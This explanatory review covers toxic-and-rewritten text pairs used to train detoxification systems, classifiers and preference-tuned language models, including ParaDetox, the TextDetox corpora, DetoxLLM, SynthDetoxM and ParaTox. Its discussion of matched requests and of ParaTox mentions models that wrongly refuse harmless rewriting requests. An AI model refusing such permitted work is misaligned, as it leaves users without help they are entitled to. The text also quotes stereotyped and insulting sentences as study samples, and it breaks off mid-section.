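# Pairs of toxic and rewritten text as a training signal for detoxification and alignment

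## What toxic and rewritten pairs are and how they enter training

A toxic-rewritten pair consists of a toxic text and a version that removes the toxicity while keeping as much of the meaning as possible. A mild example, translated from Spanish, is "This country is going to s**t" and "Things are going very badly in this country". Researchers collect thousands of these pairs to train systems that remove toxicity from online comments, classifiers that flag abuse, and the large language models behind chatbots, which developers want to stay civil.

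*MultiParaDetox* (Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko, 2024) published this pair, which illustrates a difficulty with using pairs as training data. The original is a complaint about the country that threatens no one and is rude only because of one swear word. The rewrite keeps the complaint, so a model could learn to prefer it by learning only that the swear word is bad. A model that learns which words to avoid, but not what makes a text harmful, could miss the many harmful texts that contain no such words.

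### Toxicity and its removal

Toxic text is rude, insulting, hateful or threatening enough to drive people out of a conversation. This definition is adapted from Perspective API, a free comment-scoring service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment that casts doubt on the link between toxicity and leaving, because removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. They also note that Perspective's labellers could mark a training comment as toxic for rudeness alone, although the published definition requires both rudeness and a likely exit. In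 practice, a "toxic" label often means only that a labeller found the text rude.

Explicit toxicity uses recognisable words such as swear words, slurs and insults. These are lexical cues, words or phrases that often occur in harmful text and that a program can detect without understanding the sentence. Implicit toxicity comes from what a text asserts or implies, without any offensive words. *ToxiREX* (2026) distinguishes two degrees of implicit toxicity. Someone may plainly assert something harmful in ordinary vocabulary ("Women are not as smart as men"), or may state one thing while implying another, as in complimenting someone on being surprisingly articulate.

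Rewriting works much better on explicit toxicity, because a rude text with a harmless message has a polite equivalent. Dementieva and colleagues note that when the message itself is toxic, a paraphrase can hardly remove the toxicity without changing the message, so they restricted their collection to explicit toxicity. Even so, they had to drop 54% of their Spanish inputs as impossible to detoxify, compared with 20% of the Ukrainian ones. They attribute the high Spanish figure to the source material, which tended towards hate speech, whereas they had selected the Ukrainian tweets by obscene keywords. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which replaced the human rewriters with a language model, also discarded the texts that the model would not rephrase. Collections of pairs are therefore most likely to lack texts whose message is itself toxic.

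"Detoxification" has two meanings in this literature. Text detoxification means rewriting a toxic text so that it is no longer toxic. It is a case of text style transfer, which changes a text's style while keeping its content. Dementieva and colleagues require the result to be neutral in style, keep as much of the meaning as possible, and read at least as fluently as the original. Model detoxification means changing a language model so that it produces less toxic text. A model that rewrites toxic sentences well may still produce them when given an ordinary prompt, because it then has no toxic sentence to edit and must avoid writing one itself.

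### Four uses of one pair

The most direct use of these pairs is to train a rewriting system. The toxic text is the input and the rewrite is the target. Training raises the probability that the system produces the target, much as a translation system learns from a sentence and its translation. A collection of such pairs is called a parallel corpus.

A pair can also be split into two labelled examples for training a toxicity classifier, a model that scores text for toxicity. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) observes that most classification data sets contain single texts labelled toxic or neutral, without a neutral counterpart. In such data, toxicity can easily become correlated with topic. If most training comments that mention gay people are abusive, a classifier learns to flag the word "gay", and in Jigsaw's own early tests the sentence "I am a gay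 man" scored as toxic. Including a neutral rewrite on the same topic weakens that link. It doesn't weaken the link between toxicity and swear words, and may strengthen it, since a swear word can be the only difference between the two examples.

A pair can also express a preference between two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred and the other as dispreferred. Developers have traditionally used many such pairs to train a reward model, which learns to score answers, and then trained the language model to write answers that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, which drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. For each pair, DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one, measuring both against the probabilities that a frozen copy of the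 original model gives them.

Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, used toxic-rewritten pairs as preference pairs for DPO, with the rewrite preferred over the original. Their language model makes the pairs itself. It first lists expressions from its own output that it judges toxic. Then, as it generates text, the procedure checks each new word against the list. If there is a match, the model judges whether the whole sentence is toxic and, if so, rewrites it. The list can include phrases that offend only in context, but a sentence with no listed expression is never judged, so toxicity that the list misses produces no training pairs.

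The fourth use keeps the rewrite and discards the original. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model finds and rewrites the toxic spans in a raw corpus, and the cleaned corpus then replaces the original in training. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) does something similar with a general-purpose language model and no specialised detoxifier. A model trained this way is not trained on the contrast between the two versions. It learns to imitate the cleaned text, including any implicit toxicity that a word-level clean-up missed.

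### Three kinds of pair

Papers on detoxification use "pair" to mean three different things, and what a model can learn depends heavily on which kind it is trained on.

The two texts in a toxic-rewritten pair convey roughly the same message in different words. In the extreme case they form a minimal pair, which means they differ as little as possible apart from the property under study.

Two different answers to one prompt have much less in common than a toxic text and its rewrite. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, built 24,576 pairs of such answers for DPO. They took sentences from Wikipedia as prompts and let GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, continue each one normally for the preferred answer. For the dispreferred answer, they steered the same model towards toxicity with a simple classifier trained on its internal activations.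 The two continuations may share only the prompt, so they can differ in topic, length and fluency as well as in toxicity. The steering was also strongly tied to particular words, as five of the six vocabulary items closest to the classifier's direction were obscenities. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) instead selects its pairs by toxicity score, from 25 answers per prompt by a base model and 25 by a detoxified one. The preferred answer is the least toxic one from the detoxified model, provided it scores at most 0.5, and the rejected answer's score must differ from it by more than 0.3. Any errors in the classifier's scores therefore carry over into the preferences.

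Unlike a rewrite, which keeps the meaning of a text and changes its wording, matched requests share most of their wording but differ in purpose. For example, a model should answer "Which household chemicals are dangerous together, so that I can store them apart?" but refuse "Which household chemicals should I combine to hurt my flatmate?" Such pairs target overrefusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which is also a practical problem in text detoxification. A request to clean up an insult is harmless but contains many words associated with harmful requests. *LLM in the Loop* chose OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as its rewriter because the larger GPT-4o wrongly refused more often.

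Rewriting came before preference learning, and early systems trained without pairs. Melnyk, Nogueira dos Santos and Padhi knew of no parallel corpus for offensive language, so in *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2018) they trained on separate sets of offensive and inoffensive posts. Their system converted a sentence to the inoffensive style and back, and learned partly from how closely the result matched the original. Parallel corpora arrived with *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022), which collected rewrites for more than 10,000 English sentences. By 2024 a shared research task covered nine languages, according to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026). Lee and colleagues introduced preference learning with toxicity pairs in 2024.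 A later method, described in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), trains on the same sort of continuations but is designed to erase the internal features that distinguish toxic from harmless text.

### How researchers measure toxicity

Nearly all of this work needs a measure of how toxic a text is, and for years that measure has usually been a score from Perspective API. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how closely a comment resembles comments that people called toxic, as Google's *When computers learn to swear* explains. The service scores each text in isolation, without information about who wrote it or to whom. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored one large prompt set with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, as Hartmann and colleagues report. The service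 closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements after that.

Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, is a software library from the content-moderation company Unitary. Unitary trained its three models on comments that Jigsaw had released for three public competitions, so they reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Agreement between Detoxify and Perspective is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent classifiers.

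The rescored prompt set was RealToxicityPrompts, the usual test bed for language models. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built it by drawing 25,000 web sentences from each of four bands of Perspective score and cutting every sentence in half, which gave 100,000 prompts. A language model continues each prompt 25 times, and Perspective scores the continuations. Expected maximum toxicity is the average, over prompts, of the worst score among the 25. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 even on non-toxic prompts. The corpus rewriting in *Detoxification for LLM* lowered toxicity probability from 0.42 to 0.18 for GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2.

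After a drop like that, the model may have learned to avoid harm, or it may have learned only to avoid the words that raise the score. A classifier that is sensitive to particular words will give lower scores in both cases. In an example from Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, Detoxify scores the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" at 99.70% and the same sentence without "stupid" at 0.05%.

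Melnyk and colleagues ran into this problem early on in rewriting. Their system often replaced different swear words with the same harmless word, producing sentences such as "you're big pathetic", which is still an insult. The classifier nevertheless classified 99.54% of the rewritten Reddit sentences as inoffensive. The same classifier had also sorted the training data into offensive and inoffensive posts. Hartmann and colleagues find this circularity throughout the field, with one tool used to label the data, filter it and grade the result, so the tool's errors go undetected.

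Toxicity scores are least informative about implicit toxicity, where the question is most pressing. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) compared commercial moderation services and found that Perspective and Microsoft's service were the worst at recognising implicit hate speech. Positive words such as "lucky" and "brave" tended to make the services more likely to judge a text harmless. Zhang and colleagues used Perspective to grade their models on ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit toxic statements. The share of toxic responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fell from 39.5% to 20.0% after DPO on the self-made pairs. The model's responses clearly changed, but Perspective is poorly suited to detecting whether their implicit toxicity did.

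These classifiers do more than match words against a list, though. Detoxify gives "Women are not as smart as men" a score of 91.41%, even though it contains no swear word. When Gehman and colleagues blocked GPT-2 from producing any word on a list of profanity and slurs, its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, as scored by Perspective, fell only from 0.48 to 0.43, while further training on non-toxic text brought it down to 0.23. Perspective must be detecting more than the listed words, but these averages don't show how much more.

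### The question in testable form

We can distinguish the two explanations by choosing texts on which they predict different behaviour. A model that learned to recognise harm should reject harmful text without lexical cues and accept harmless text that contains them, while a model that learned only the cues should do the opposite.

| Text | Model that learned the harm | Model that learned only words |
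|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with lexical cues | objects | objects |
| Harmful, without lexical cues | objects | accepts |
| Harmless, with lexical cues | accepts | objects |
| Harmless, without lexical cues | accepts | accepts |

Only the two middle rows distinguish between models, and a model has to pass both. A model that objects to everything passes the second row, and one that accepts everything passes the third. On Unitary's two examples, Detoxify correctly flags the stereotype about women but wrongly flags the sentence about a stupid essay. A classifier objects by giving a high toxicity score, a reward model by giving a low reward, and a language model by refusing or declining to continue in the same way. The second row is difficult for a rewriting system, because a text whose message is itself harmful may have no acceptable rewrite.

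Passing the test does not show that a model learned from the pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before any detoxification training, could already separate ToxiGen's toxic statements from its benign ones almost perfectly (0.995, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), yet it still gave toxic responses to 39.5% of their test prompts. An experiment on what a model learns from pairs therefore has to compare the same model before and after training, on texts from the two middle rows.

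## Corpus studies of what the rewrites change

A model can learn from a pair only through the differences between its two texts, which researchers have counted and classified in several corpora. If nearly every edit removes a swear word, the pairs offer little evidence about any other kind of harm. These counts show which cues a model could learn, but not which ones it uses, because several cues often change together in one pair, and a model that has already learned a lot about insults may generalize beyond the edits.

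### The ParaDetox pipeline

ParaDetox, the English corpus from 2022, was the template for most of the other human-written collections discussed here. Logacheva and colleagues built it on Yandex.Toloka, a platform that pays people to do small online tasks, and had paid workers check the results in further rounds instead of using expert reviewers.

They trained a toxicity classifier on a million Jigsaw comments and used it to score sentences from Jigsaw's data and from the Reddit and Twitter posts that Nogueira dos Santos, Melnyk and Padhi had used for their 2018 rewriting system. They kept sentences of 5 to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the classifier labeled toxic with more than 80% confidence, and took 7,000 from each source. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 would mean that it missed no toxic comment and flagged no harmless one, so the selection almost certainly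 included some harmless sentences.

Three workers were then asked to rewrite each sentence so that it no longer sounded offensive but kept its meaning. They could instead click "I can't rewrite the text" and give a reason: the text was meaningless, the text was not offensive, or removing the offence would change the meaning.

Workers then checked each rewrite for meaning and toxicity. The first check compared the rewrite with the original, and workers judged whether the two meant the same. If it passed, workers said whether it contained "offenses or swear words". Three to five people answered each question. A statistical method gave more weight to people who usually agreed with the others, and the team kept only verdicts with a confidence above 90%.

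Workers earned two cents per page of five rewriting tasks and were paid only for rewrites that passed both checks. They were paid for declining a sentence only if at least one other worker had also declined it. The team also banned workers who copied the input, wrote fewer than three tokens, or more than doubled the input's length.

These rules favour small edits. Someone who deletes the only swear word in a sentence will almost certainly pass both checks, whereas rewording the sentence thoroughly takes longer, pays the same and is more likely to fail the meaning check. Logacheva and colleagues did not vary the payment to test this, but the edits they collected are what one would expect from these incentives.

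Of the 21,000 input sentences, 12,610 received at least one accepted rewrite, for a total of 20,437 rewrites. The corpus cost $811.55, or about four cents per rewrite. The public release by Logacheva and colleagues contains 11,939 of the rewritten sentences, with 19,766 rewrites. The other 671, with one rewrite each, make up the test set.

### What the workers changed

The workers changed little, although nobody had told them to edit sparingly. Logacheva and colleagues found an average of 1.36 changes per rewrite, counting each deletion, insertion or replacement of a word or of several adjacent words as one change. The average length fell from 12.1 to 10.4 tokens. The researchers also calculated what share of the changes removed or replaced a common swear word.

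| Source | Swear words deleted or replaced | Other wording deleted | Other wording replaced | Other wording inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 28.1% | 26% | 41% | 5.7% |
| Twitter | 22.1% | 23% | 47% | 8.2% |
| Jigsaw | 2.9% | 30% | 60% | 6.8% |

(The paper's running text gives 22% for Reddit and 30% for Twitter, apparently with the two sources swapped.)

At 1.34 changes per Reddit rewrite, 28.1% comes to roughly 38 swear-word edits per 100 rewrites. The list of swear words covered only a handful of common obscenities and their variants, so the remaining edits may also replace offensive words. For example, changing "moron" to "person" in the Jigsaw sentence "so why would anyone believe this moron?" counts as a change to other wording, as does changing "some idiots" to "some people". The figures are therefore a lower bound on the share of edits that target an offensive word. For Jigsaw,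 where plain insults seem to be common, the true share could be many times 3%.

Some edits had nothing to do with offence. Workers corrected capital letters, punctuation and typing errors such as "dont", and they replaced colloquial phrases with more standard ones. They also overcorrected, replacing neutral words such as "dead", "murder" and "penis" with euphemisms. Logacheva and colleagues infer that workers treated any sensitive topic as inappropriate.

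A model can also tell the two halves of the corpus apart because the rewritten half is shorter, tidier and more formal, and probably mentions death and sex less often. Logacheva and colleagues hypothesise that the rewrites also resemble translationese, the slightly unnatural language of translated texts, which differs in vocabulary and grammar from text written from scratch. If they are right, a classifier trained on the pairs could partly learn to recognise rewrites, which would not help it classify ordinary comments.

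A more direct problem is that some texts in the toxic half of ParaDetox are harmless despite containing obscenities. The published examples include "dude ham sandwich is the good sh*t", which praises a sandwich; "now i feel like an a*s", which insults only its author; and one that calls something hilarious, with an obscenity for emphasis. By presenting such texts as needing correction, ParaDetox supports the rule that certain words are bad whatever the sentence means.

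Pairs mined from existing paraphrases differ from those written for detoxification. Logacheva and colleagues also searched ParaNMT, a collection of English paraphrases produced by machine translation, for pairs of one toxic and one neutral sentence. Automatic filters found 500,000 candidates, about 1% of the collection. Workers checked a sample of 6,000 and approved 1,393. These pairs average 2.54 changes, nearly twice as many as ParaDetox pairs, and only 2.8% of the changes involve a listed swear word. Training on them exposes a model to a wider range of differences, but many are accidents of translation unrelated to toxicity.

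### The sentences that workers could not rewrite

Two fifths of the inputs, 8,390 sentences, did not produce pairs because workers declined to rewrite them, the rewrites failed a check, or the verdicts were too uncertain to keep. Only 3,054 of Jigsaw's 7,000 sentences received an accepted rewrite, compared with 4,947 from Reddit and 4,609 from Twitter. Swear words also account for the fewest edits in Jigsaw, which suggests that sentences are harder to rewrite when the offence doesn't come from a swear word.

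One of the failures reads "obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives". None of the workers who tried could detoxify it, and they gave its toxic content as the reason. The sentence has no offensive word to delete. Dropping "obviously" makes it less sneering but leaves the claim intact. "Some feminists find family life difficult" is milder but makes a different claim. "I disagree with feminists about the family" would pass the toxicity check but should fail the meaning check, because it drops the claim about feminists as mothers. A pair had to pass both checks to enter the corpus, and it is hard to think of a rewrite of this sentence that could.

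Explicit insults can be impossible to rewrite for the same reason. Workers could not rewrite "they simply are too stupid to do otherwise", because the insult is the whole claim. They had no trouble with a sentence saying that "some idiots" no longer believe in national sovereignty, because the insult only identifies the people concerned and the claim about sovereignty survives without it. A text can be rewritten only if some content remains once the rudeness is removed.

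ParaDetox therefore contains few texts whose message is itself harmful. The task causes this gap, so it would remain even if annotators followed the instructions perfectly.

The pipeline also discards harmless sentences with alarming words, which would be valuable for training a classifier, because they need no rewrite and so produce no pair. Workers marked some sentences as not toxic that the classifier had labelled toxic with more than 80% confidence. Examples include a prediction that Trump "will keep on committing political suicide" and a question about how students of colour can be expected to learn in an environment of white supremacy. The workers' label isn't fully reliable, however, since the same group includes "you people complete lack morals".

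Logacheva and colleagues did not report how often workers gave each reason for declining, so the size of the gap is unknown. They published the sentences marked as impossible to rewrite, which other researchers could sort by reason and use as test material.

The toxicity check may also miss some hostility. One accepted rewrite changes "delete the page and shut up" to "Delete the page and stay silent", which removes the rude-sounding phrase but keeps the order to be quiet.

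### Experts, other languages and the TextDetox corpora

The other English parallel corpus from 2022 is APPDIA, by Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani, which covers offensive conversations on social media. According to *MultiParaDetox* (Dementieva and colleagues), expert sociolinguists annotated APPDIA, whereas crowd workers both wrote and checked ParaDetox. Experts may choose better rewrites, and they don't have to satisfy a checker to earn a fraction of a cent. But when the meaning of a sentence is itself offensive, even experts can't remove the offense and keep the meaning.

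*MultiParaDetox* extended the crowdsourcing pipeline to Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish. It collected rewrites for 2,122 Ukrainian and 337 Spanish sentences. The Russian figures are inconsistent. The paper lists about 8,500 rewritten sentences with 1.83 rewrites each, which would give about 15,600 rewrites, but it lists only 11,200. Native speakers checked 100 pairs per language and found fewer than 10% unsuitable. The paper describes the task as paraphrasing "from the rude to neutral style" and says that toxicity such as sarcasm or racism would need a more sophisticated definition.

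TextDetox is a shared task in which research teams test their systems on the same sentences. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024) present the data for its 2024 edition in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*. They added German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Amharic to the four existing languages and selected 1,000 pairs per language, 400 for training and 600 for testing. Hired native speakers or members of the research groups wrote the new rewrites, without a crowdsourcing platform.

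The 2024 data cover only explicit toxicity, which the paper limits to "vulgar or profane language". The overall message may be toxic or neutral, but it should not involve deep insults or hatred towards individuals or groups. A sentence may therefore still be somewhat toxic after the vulgar words are removed.

For 2025 the organisers extended the task to 15 languages, adding Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English). Their own paper, Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, doesn't repeat the restriction in its task rules or its general collection guidelines. Some of the language teams nevertheless applied filters with a similar effect:

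- The Hebrew team had a language model sort forum comments into explicitly offensive, implicitly offensive and inoffensive, and kept only the explicit ones.
- The Italian team started from tweets in data sets on misogyny and on hatred of gay and transgender people, then used Perspective scores to drop both the mildest and the most severe.
- The French team asked the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether each Reddit sentence could be detoxified at all. The model rejected about half of the sentences that Perspective scored at 75 or more out of 100, but only 22% of those between 50 and 75.

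How a team finds its toxic sentences strongly affects how many of them it can rewrite, as the contrast between the Spanish and Ukrainian inputs suggested. The shares below come from the candidate and pair counts in the four papers.

| Language | Where the candidates came from | Candidates | Share rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | Tweets containing listed obscenities | 2,700 | 79% |
| Chinese | Comments with one to five listed toxic words | 1,380 | 72% |
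| English | Comments and posts flagged by a classifier | 21,000 | 60% |
| Arabic | Mostly data sets of hate speech and abuse | 2,100 | 56% |
| Spanish | A hate speech data set and tweets found by keyword | 720 | 47% |
| Hindi | Posts labelled offensive or profane | 2,328 | 43% |
| Amharic | Tweets labelled offensive | 2,995 | 33% |
| German | Comments labelled offensive, toxic or hateful | 3,521 | 31% |
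| Japanese | Forum sentences found by keyword | 3,488 | 17% |

The share of texts that could be rewritten was highest in the two languages where researchers searched for listed words and required those words to make up less than half of the text. When they started with sentences that people had labelled as offensive or hateful, they usually had to discard more than half. A keyword search isn't enough by itself. In Japanese, the annotator rejected most of the sentences, which came from an anonymous forum, because they were entirely toxic and left nothing to keep.

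The comparison is rough, since the teams had different annotators and standards. The Amharic and Chinese totals are also exactly 1,000, the number the project needed, so those shares may partly reflect when the annotators stopped. Still, the pattern fits what happened with ParaDetox. A corpus is easy to build from sentences whose toxicity lies in words that can be removed, so researchers who want a large corpus have a practical reason to look for such sentences.

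### Edits in nine languages

In the 2024 paper, Dementieva and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe all 9,000 pairs. For each toxic text and its rewrite, the model rated toxicity as low, medium or high, chose keywords for tone and sentiment, and listed negative words. In every language, toxicity shifted from high in the originals towards medium or low in the rewrites. The originals were mostly aggressive, derogatory, vulgar and insulting, while the rewrites were informal or neutral in style and sometimes kept a negative or critical undertone.

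GPT-4 also described how each toxic text had been rewritten. Deletions ranged from 14% of edits in Chinese to 60% in Spanish, and rephrasing from 26% in Spanish to 84% in Chinese. Insertions never exceeded 14%. In English, 27% of edits were deletions, 60% rephrasing and 13% insertions. The paper lists Jigsaw as the source of its English sentences, and the program that counted edits in the Jigsaw part of ParaDetox had found similar shares of 32%, 61% and 7%. Dementieva and colleagues conclude that local edits with fluent substitutes are generally enough.

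The most frequent toxic terms vary considerably between languages. The top five in English are four obscenities and "idiot". The German list includes "Lügenpresse" (lying press) and "Asylanten", a word for asylum seekers, neither of which is a swear word. In Hindi and Amharic, animal names are common insults, and the Amharic list contains the word for "dog". English obscenities are a fairly reliable sign of rudeness, though not of harm, but the word for "dog" indicates either only when it is applied to a person. A model that merely learned to avoid the word would therefore often be wrong.

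Deletion also works better for some kinds of toxicity than for others. Dementieva and colleagues sorted the English texts into three clusters by their descriptions. Vulgar and hostile texts mainly needed profanity removed. Informal, playful texts needed a small adjustment, sometimes with a polite phrase added. Condescending or derogatory texts, some of them biased by gender or race, needed much heavier rephrasing. So even a corpus restricted to vulgar language contains some pairs that differ by more than a single word.

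Native speakers reviewed GPT-4's descriptions and agreed with 98% of them, but they also noticed that the model overreacted to certain keywords. A model with that bias will tend to attribute toxicity to keywords. The choice of sentences is a more serious limitation. Human annotators had already removed every sentence they could not rewrite, so the finding that local edits suffice holds for the sentences that remained and is weak evidence about toxic text in general.

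Dementieva and colleagues tried to make the edits in the 2025 task less mechanical by telling the language teams to delete text only when they could find no neutral alternative. In the French part, a single annotator with a doctorate in computational linguistics wrote all 600 rewrites. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then classified 96% of them as not offensive. It labelled 61.6% as slightly changed in tone, another 24.3% as reduced in emotional intensity, and only 10.8% as fully unchanged in content. Some loss of meaning seems normal even in careful work, because anger is part of what an angry comment conveys.

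### Pairs written by language models

Language models can produce pairs far faster than people can. Using them also removes the incentive that paid crowd workers have to avoid rewriting whole sentences. But the filters that researchers then apply to the output introduce their own biases.

Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024) used GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, to build the corpus for *DetoxLLM: A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*. They sampled texts from sources including Wikipedia, Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. The model wrote a non-toxic version of each toxic text and a toxic version of each non-toxic one, so the toxic half of some pairs is machine-written. The researchers then filtered the pairs with six toxicity classifiers, each trained on a different data set. They kept a pair if at least one classifier flagged the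 toxic text and all six cleared the non-toxic one. They report that 16,212 of 22,614 items passed, and they trained their rewriting models on the 6,712 from Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter.

This filter keeps implicit toxicity out of the toxic half if none of the six classifiers detects it, and keeps harmless text out of the other half if it contains a word that triggers any of them. Both kinds of text could help separate harm from wording. Without them, the two halves differ clearly on the cues that classifiers already use.

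DetoxLLM is more inclusive than ParaDetox in another respect. Khondaker and colleagues kept texts that can't be detoxified without changing their meaning, and accepted rewrites that do change it. A sentence like the one about feminists could therefore appear in this corpus if a classifier flagged it. ChatGPT labelled each pair as a paraphrase or not, and the team trained a separate detector on those labels to warn users when a rewrite has altered the message. The paper acknowledges that no person inspected the pairs directly. It compares the corpus with human data indirectly, by measuring how trained models perform on ParaDetox's test sentences.

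*SynthDetoxM* (Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues, 2025) contains 16,000 pairs, 4,000 each in German, French, Spanish and Russian. The team split texts that people had labelled as toxic into sentences and dropped those in which Perspective marked no toxic passage. Nine open models then rewrote the remaining sentences, with ten example pairs in the prompt. A classifier removed refusals, and another filter removed rewrites that did not at least halve the toxicity score. From the remaining candidates, the team chose those with the highest product of non-toxicity and similarity to the original.

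They then counted the words in each half that appear on published lists of toxic terms. In Spanish the number fell from 2,089 in the toxic texts to 27 in the rewrites, in Russian from 4,467 to 14 and in German from 323 to 102. The German figures are low partly because the German list has only 247 entries, compared with 1,200 for Spanish and 141,000 for Russian. The 4,000 toxic Spanish texts contain only 2,089 listed words, so at least 1,911 of the texts contain none. People may have labeled these texts as toxic because of misspelled or unlisted insults, or because of the message. The word count can't distinguish these possibilities, although the paper states that it deals only with explicit toxicity.

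Moskovskiy and colleagues found that models trained on their synthetic pairs generally scored higher than models trained on equally many human-written TextDetox pairs. They suggest that human rewrites may be too complex or nuanced for small models to learn from. Another possible reason is that they selected their pairs with the same kinds of toxicity and similarity scores that they later used to grade the models. Neither explanation shows which corpus contains more information about harm.

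Some of the supposedly neutral rewrites are still insulting. One synthetic German pair replaces a vulgar way of asking how stupid someone must be with "Wie verwirrt muss man sein?" (How confused does one have to be?). In a human-written German pair, which the team gave to the models as an example to imitate, the original compares the Green party to a boil on the "arse" of the world. The rewrite still calls the Greens a boil of the world, but Perspective's score fell from 0.548 to 0.267. The pair therefore presents demeaning text without swear words as acceptable output.

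ParaTox comes closest to covering implicit toxicity. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built it in *CausalDetox* to study which internal parts of a language model produce toxic text. Their seed sentences come from ToxiGen and Implicit Hate, two collections in which much of the hatred is implicit. However, 3,747 of the 6,514 ToxiGen sentences are non-toxic, as are half of the 14,200 from Implicit Hate. For each seed, the open model Vicuna-13B wrote both texts in the pair, a polite paraphrase and a toxic one. The team chose Vicuna partly because the Llama models they tried often refused to write toxic text.

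The only filter removed blank, irrelevant or nonsensical output. All the polite versions passed, as did 88.4% of the toxic versions for ToxiGen and 99.57% for Implicit Hate, which implies just under 20,000 usable pairs. Wang and colleagues describe the pairs as lexically minimal, but they don't report the number of edits or any check that the two versions mean the same thing. The model wrote each version separately from the seed, so both can drift from it in different ways. The team also didn't compare the pairs with human rewrites, and they acknowledge that the pairs may lack the diversity of human writing.

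The listed average toxicity score is 0.33 for the ToxiGen part and 0.41 for the Implicit Hate part, compared with 0.89 for ParaDetox. The low scores could mean that the corpus captures harm without lexical cues, as one would hope, or that many of Vicuna's toxic versions were not very toxic. Without human ratings of the pairs, we can't tell which explanation is right.

### Whether a faithful rewrite can remove implicit harm

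Wang and colleagues define the ideal pair in the language of causal inference. The toxic text is what the non-toxic text would have been if toxicity had been switched on and everything else had stayed the same:

$$x^{+} := x^{-}_{\text{toxicity}=\text{True}}$$

The definition assumes that toxicity can vary while the content stays fixed. This is reasonable for the praise of the ham sandwich, because removing the obscenity doesn't change the speaker's opinion of the sandwich. The assumption fails for "Women are not as smart as men", where the content itself is harmful. A politer wording might even make the claim more persuasive.

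Between these extremes are sentences whose hostility lies in a description that can be removed. One human-written example in *SynthDetoxM* is a German post complaining that the state of Hesse is hiring eight psychologists just for young "invaders". The word is not a swear word, but it implies that the young people are enemies. The rewrite calls them immigrants, which removes that implication and keeps the complaint about public spending. One classifier's toxicity score fell from 0.486 to 0.004, while Perspective's fell only from 0.397 to 0.313. A faithful rewrite can remove some implicit harm if the sentence also makes a point that doesn't depend on it. Such pairs would be especially useful for training, because a model can't rely on obscenities to learn how the two versions differ.

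When the claim itself is harmful, a rewrite can't both remove the harm and keep the meaning. ParaDetox drops such sentences, and DetoxLLM keeps them but lets the meaning change. Wang and colleagues provide an example of such a change, though it comes from the language model they steered away from toxicity and not from ParaTox itself. The unsteered model wrote that women should all submit to their husbands, while the steered version called this an outdated notion and recommended mutual respect. The second text contradicts the first, so no meaning check should accept it as a paraphrase. It may still be good training data for a language model, which needs to learn what to say and doesn't have to preserve a hateful claim. But the two texts then differ in their claims as well as their wording, which makes them more like two competing answers to a prompt than a toxic text and its rewrite.

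## Comparative trials of rewriting systems

If most pairs differ by only an offensive word or two, a program that deletes listed words should be hard to beat. Most trials of rewriting systems test this by including such a program as a baseline. The gap between its score and a trained system's score roughly measures how much training on pairs improves on deleting listed words.

### Six ways to rewrite one sentence

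Logacheva and colleagues published the outputs of four systems for the sentence "your types of examples are idiotic."

The simplest system deletes every word that appears in a list of toxic words, which can leave a fragment such as "your types of examples are." This removes the insult but also the point of the sentence. Deletion needs no training, but it can't remove toxicity expressed without the listed words.

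David Dale and colleagues introduced CondBERT in 2021. It masks the words most typical of toxic text and replaces them using BERT, a language model that learned to guess hidden words from the words around them. CondBERT marks down BERT's suggestions if they are toxic or far in meaning from the original word. In one example, it replaced "idiotic" with "very interesting" to produce "your types of examples are very interesting." It turned an insult into a compliment because both phrases fit the surrounding words.

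ParaGeDi, from the same group, writes a new sentence word by word. A paraphrasing model estimates how probable each next word $y_t$ is, given the original sentence $x$ and the words written so far. Language models trained on toxic and on neutral text estimate how likely the result is to be neutral, and ParaGeDi multiplies the two estimates:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, \text{neutral}) \propto p_{\text{paraphrase}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\cdot p_{\text{style}}(\text{neutral} \mid y_{\le t})^{w}$$

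The exponent $w$ sets how much the style counts. ParaGeDi's output, "Your types of examples are weird", is still a criticism, but a different one.

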